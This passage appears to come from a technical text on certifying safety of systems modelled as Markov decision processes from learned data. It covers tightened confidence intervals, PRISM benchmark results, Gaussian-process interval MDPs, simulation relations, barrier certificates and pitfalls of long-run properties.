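The polytope can be empty. In the interference example from the section on model error, with 10,000 transmissions at each of three positions, no pair of reliabilities fits all three intervals. If the model is correct, the polytope is empty with probability at most δ, so an empty polytope is evidence against the model. In that case, Schnitzer and colleagues use the original intervals instead. This is safe only if the designer also stops pooling data from transitions that share a formula, because pooling relies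 on the model now in doubt.

### What the benchmarks show

Schnitzer and colleagues built these methods into the model checker PRISM, which computes the probability that a model satisfies a stated property. They simulated 100,000 runs with random actions on each benchmark, set δ = 0.001, and bounded the value of the true system's optimal policy. The table gives the lower and upper bounds for the largest instance of each of four benchmarks.

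| Benchmark | States | Original intervals | Box around parameters | Tightened intervals | Separate choice per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover: probability of completing its task | 1,749,083 | 0 to 0.877 | 0.044 to 0.922 | 0.599 to 0.635 | No result in 2 hours |
| Aircraft: probability of avoiding a collision | 294,458 | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.550 to 0.928 | 0.754 to 0.850 | 0.769 to 0.838 |
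| Customer engagement: expected cost | 19,994 | 39.1 to 45.4 | 24 to 687 | 41.3 to 43.8 | 41.3 to 43.8 |
| Two parallel betting games: expected money | 151,556 | 13 to 110 | 25.4 to 31.7 | No result in 2 hours | No result in 2 hours |

For the rover, the original intervals give no guarantee, while the tightened ones determine the probability to within 0.04 using the same data. Six parameters determine all 1,543 formulas in this model. Tightening increased the running time only from 2,169 to 2,306 seconds. Tightening failed on the betting games because that model has 185,209 formulas, each needing its own linear programs.

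When the learner collected its own data by repeatedly following the policy that looked best under the most favourable model in the set, it needed up to ten times fewer runs with the tighter sets to certify the same value. But the theorem assumes independent transition samples, and here earlier outcomes determine where the learner samples next. The binomial intervals are therefore no longer guaranteed to hold, for the reason given in the section on confidence ellipsoids. Splitting δ over all possible numbers of trials would restore the guarantee. With 643 formulas, as in the smallest of the three rover models, and up to ten million trials each, this would make the intervals about 1.5 times as wide.

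Schnitzer and colleagues also tried a confidence ellipsoid, tightening the intervals over it in the same way. On the smallest rover model it gave a range of 0.476 to 0.525, wider than the polytope's 0.488 to 0.515. This is probably because exact binomial intervals shrink when a probability is near 0 or 1, while the ellipsoid is always built using the noise of a fair coin. On the largest aircraft model the ellipsoid gave the narrower range, 0.768 to 0.844, although Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that the polytope was consistently tighter.

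The ellipsoid in this comparison is too small, however. The regression includes each transition once for every possible next state, so a transmission enters once as "success" and once as "failure". The two errors are equal and opposite, so the second entry adds no information, but it still doubles the transmission's contribution to the Gram matrix. The noise constant R must be 1/√2 to compensate, but the paper uses ½.

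In all these experiments, the simulated system follows the assumed formulas exactly, so its misspecification level ζ is 0. The results measure how much a correct structure helps, but not how often a designer would get it right.

### Certifying a policy chosen from the same data

By the soundness argument in the first section, a designer may use the same log to search for the best policy and to certify it. Schnitzer and colleagues state their lower bound "for any policy". Read literally, this covers only a policy fixed before the data arrive, but their proof also covers a policy chosen using the data.

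Testing policies directly lacks this property because of the spurious correlation described in the section on low-rank models. Suppose an engineer tries each of 100 routes 100 times, and every route has a true success rate of 0.9. If the engineer then reports an exact one-sided 95% lower bound for the route with the best record, that bound exceeds 0.9, and is therefore wrong, about 91% of the time.

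### Continuous states: bands, grids and interval MDPs

A rover's position and speed are continuous, so its states do not fit in a table. Jackson and colleagues use the Gaussian-process bands from the section on kernel models to build an interval MDP that a model checker can process:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to each state coordinate under each action. Cover the region of interest with a grid of cells, and add one state for everything outside, which the model never leaves.
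2. For each cell and action, find a box that encloses all predicted next states, and the largest posterior standard deviation in the cell.
3. For each target cell, check whether the box lies inside it with a margin ε to spare. If so, the transition probability is at least the confidence that the prediction error is below ε. If the box misses the target by at least ε, the probability is at most 1 minus that confidence. If the box straddles the boundary, the interval runs from 0 to 1.
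4. Compute the lowest and highest probability of satisfying the safety property from each cell, over all actions and all choices within the intervals.

The result divides the cells into those where the property's probability certainly meets the threshold, those where it certainly does not, and those that are undecided. Because the calculation minimises over actions, a certified cell is safe under every control strategy. The property can be more complex than avoiding a set, for example "with probability at least 0.95, reach D before entering O".

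Choosing ε involves a trade-off. In the 2020 version, Jackson and colleagues used 1,000 observations of two-dimensional systems, cells of side 0.25 and a single ε for all transitions. With ε = 0.12 they certified large regions for ten steps. As they reduced ε, the certified region shrank to almost nothing, because the band could no longer guarantee such small errors. The later version sets ε separately for each pair of cells, at the distance between the box and the boundary of the target.

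In one of the later case studies, a linear system had to reach D while avoiding O. With 100 observations, the method certified only part of the region it certified when the dynamics were known. The certified part grew with 500 and 2,000 observations, but at a slowing rate. Verifying a nonlinear system with two state variables, 2,000 observations and 16,384 cells took 91.2 hours, or about 20 seconds per cell, with most of the time spent on step 2. The same resolution with four state variables would need about 270 million cells, which at that rate would take 170 years on the same machine.

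A coarse grid also loses information in the data. Suppose the position follows x′ = 0.9x exactly and one cell covers 1 to 1.25. Its image runs from 0.9 to 1.125, which partly overlaps the cell, so the probability of staying there gets the interval 0 to 1. The adversary can then keep the rover in the cell forever, although the real rover leaves within three steps. Samari and colleagues point out that failing to find a controller on a sound abstraction, meaning one whose guarantees carry over to the real system, does not show that none exists.

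The dynamics here are deterministic, so every true transition has probability 0 or 1. The intermediate probabilities in this interval MDP come from the chance that the band is wrong, which the model checker treats as a fresh random event at each step. Suppose the rover can reach a crater only by two successive moves, each of which the band rules out with confidence 0.8. The interval MDP then gives each move a probability of at most 0.2 and the fall a probability of at most 0.04. But one unlucky dataset can make the band wrong about both moves. This may happen with probability up to 0.2, and the rover then falls on every run.

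A designer can avoid this by fixing δ for the band in advance and marking each transition as possible or impossible. The band holds at all states simultaneously, so the soundness argument applies and the result has confidence 1 − δ.

Jackson and colleagues bound the norm of the unknown function f by the largest value of |f| divided by the square root of the kernel's smallest value. This bound is not valid in general. For example, with the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) on the interval from −½ to ½, the function x·exp(−x²/2) has norm 1, but the formula gives 0.57.

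### Relating the model to the system without a grid

Total variation distance can be large even when a model differs from the real system only by small shifts that feedback would correct. A simulation relation avoids this problem by pairing each state of the model with nearby states of the real system, so that paired states stay paired.

Suppose a cart under a fixed controller follows x′ = ax + w, where w has a standard deviation of 0.1. Regression has shown that a is within 0.02 of 0.5, and the edges of the track are at ±10. Near an edge, the predicted mean may be off by 0.2, or two standard deviations, so the total variation distance is 0.68 per step and the simulation lemma is useless. Now run the model x̂′ = 0.5x̂ + w next to the real cart, from the same starting point and with the same noise. The gap e = x − x̂ satisfies

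e′ = (a − 0.5)x + 0.5e.

While the cart is on the track, the first term is at most 0.2 in size, so the gap never exceeds 0.4. If the model stays within ±9.6, the cart therefore stays within ±10. So the probability that the model stays within ±9.6 is a lower bound on the probability that the real cart stays within ±10, over any number of steps. This bound holds at the confidence level of the regression.

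Samari and colleagues describe methods that also design the controller on the simpler model, with an interface function that translates the model's inputs into inputs for the real system. If the interface must track the model's state during operation, pairing the states becomes harder, because recovering w from the measurements requires the unknown a. The designer can then guarantee only that paired states stay paired with a probability somewhat below 1 at each step, so the guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows.

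### Certificates that cover all parameters at once

A barrier certificate replaces the grid with one function B of the state. B must be non-negative everywhere and at least 1 at unsafe states. At every safe state, its expected value after one step must not exceed its current value. B is then a supermartingale until the system becomes unsafe. Ville's inequality, which also underlies the confidence ellipsoid, bounds the probability of ever becoming unsafe by the value of B at the starting state.

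Suppose the rover is s cells from the edge of a crater. At each step it moves one cell away if a message arrives on link 1, which has probability θ₁, and slides one cell closer if the message is lost. The function B(s) = ((1 − θ₁)/θ₁)ˢ equals 1 at the edge, and its expected value after each step equals its current value. B(s) is therefore an upper bound on the probability of ever falling in, for any starting distance s. Every θ₁ in the confidence interval is at least 0.741, so the probability of ever falling from five cells away is at most (0.259/0.741)⁵ ≈ 0.005.

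Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, automate the search for such functions. They treat the parameters as extra state variables that never change, which turns a parametric MDP into an ordinary one and lets the certificate depend on both θ and s. Because θ stays constant during a run, the adversary cannot switch parameters between steps, as it can in a rectangular relaxation. Their algorithms handle systems whose states, actions and transitions can be described by polynomial formulas, and they tested a prototype on random walks over continuous states. As with every certificate method, the system may still be safe if the search fails.

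Mallik and Žikelić distinguish properties that hold for all strategies from properties that hold for some strategy. The distinction matters for learned sets because, in their definition of the second kind, the strategy may depend on θ. Suppose the rover sends one message, and the two channels' reliabilities are either (0.95, 0.6) or (0.6, 0.95). In each case one channel succeeds with probability 0.95, so the "some strategy" property holds at 0.95. But a controller that doesn't know which case it is in, and always uses the same channel, can guarantee only 0.6. A designer with a confidence set for θ should therefore fix the controller before verifying the property, or require the property for all strategies.

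Their synthesis algorithm splits the parameter space into a region where the property holds and one where it fails, leaving a small part undecided. For a fixed controller, the designer needs to run the algorithm only once. After each new batch of data, the designer only has to check whether the confidence set lies inside the region where the property holds.

### Long-run properties and impossible transitions

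Suppose the rover has crossed a ridge a million times without falling. At δ = 0.05, the confidence interval for the probability of a fall per crossing is 0 to 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the chance of surviving the next twenty crossings is at least 0.9999. But over an unlimited number of crossings, the rover will eventually fall if the probability of a fall per crossing is any positive constant. No finite log can exclude a small positive value, so the worst-case probability of never falling is 0 unless the designer knows from the physics that a fall is impossible.

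The reverse happens when the property requires something to occur eventually. If the rover has tried to reach a satellite from a valley 1,000 times without success, the success probability per attempt is between 0 and 0.003, so the worst-case probability of ever getting through is 0. If the designer knows that success is possible, this worst-case probability becomes 1 without further data.

Schnitzer and colleagues note that dynamic programming handles such intervals correctly for simple properties such as reaching a target. Richer long-run properties can depend on which transitions exist, and an interval that includes 0 lets the adversary remove a transition. Methods for such properties therefore often assume that the designer knows every possible successor, and replace a lower limit of 0 with a small positive number. The size of that number does not affect whether the rover ever gets through,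 but it does affect the worst-case expected waiting time, which is 1,000 attempts for a lower limit of 0.001 and a million for 10⁻⁶. This bound is valid only if the true probability is at least as large as the limit.
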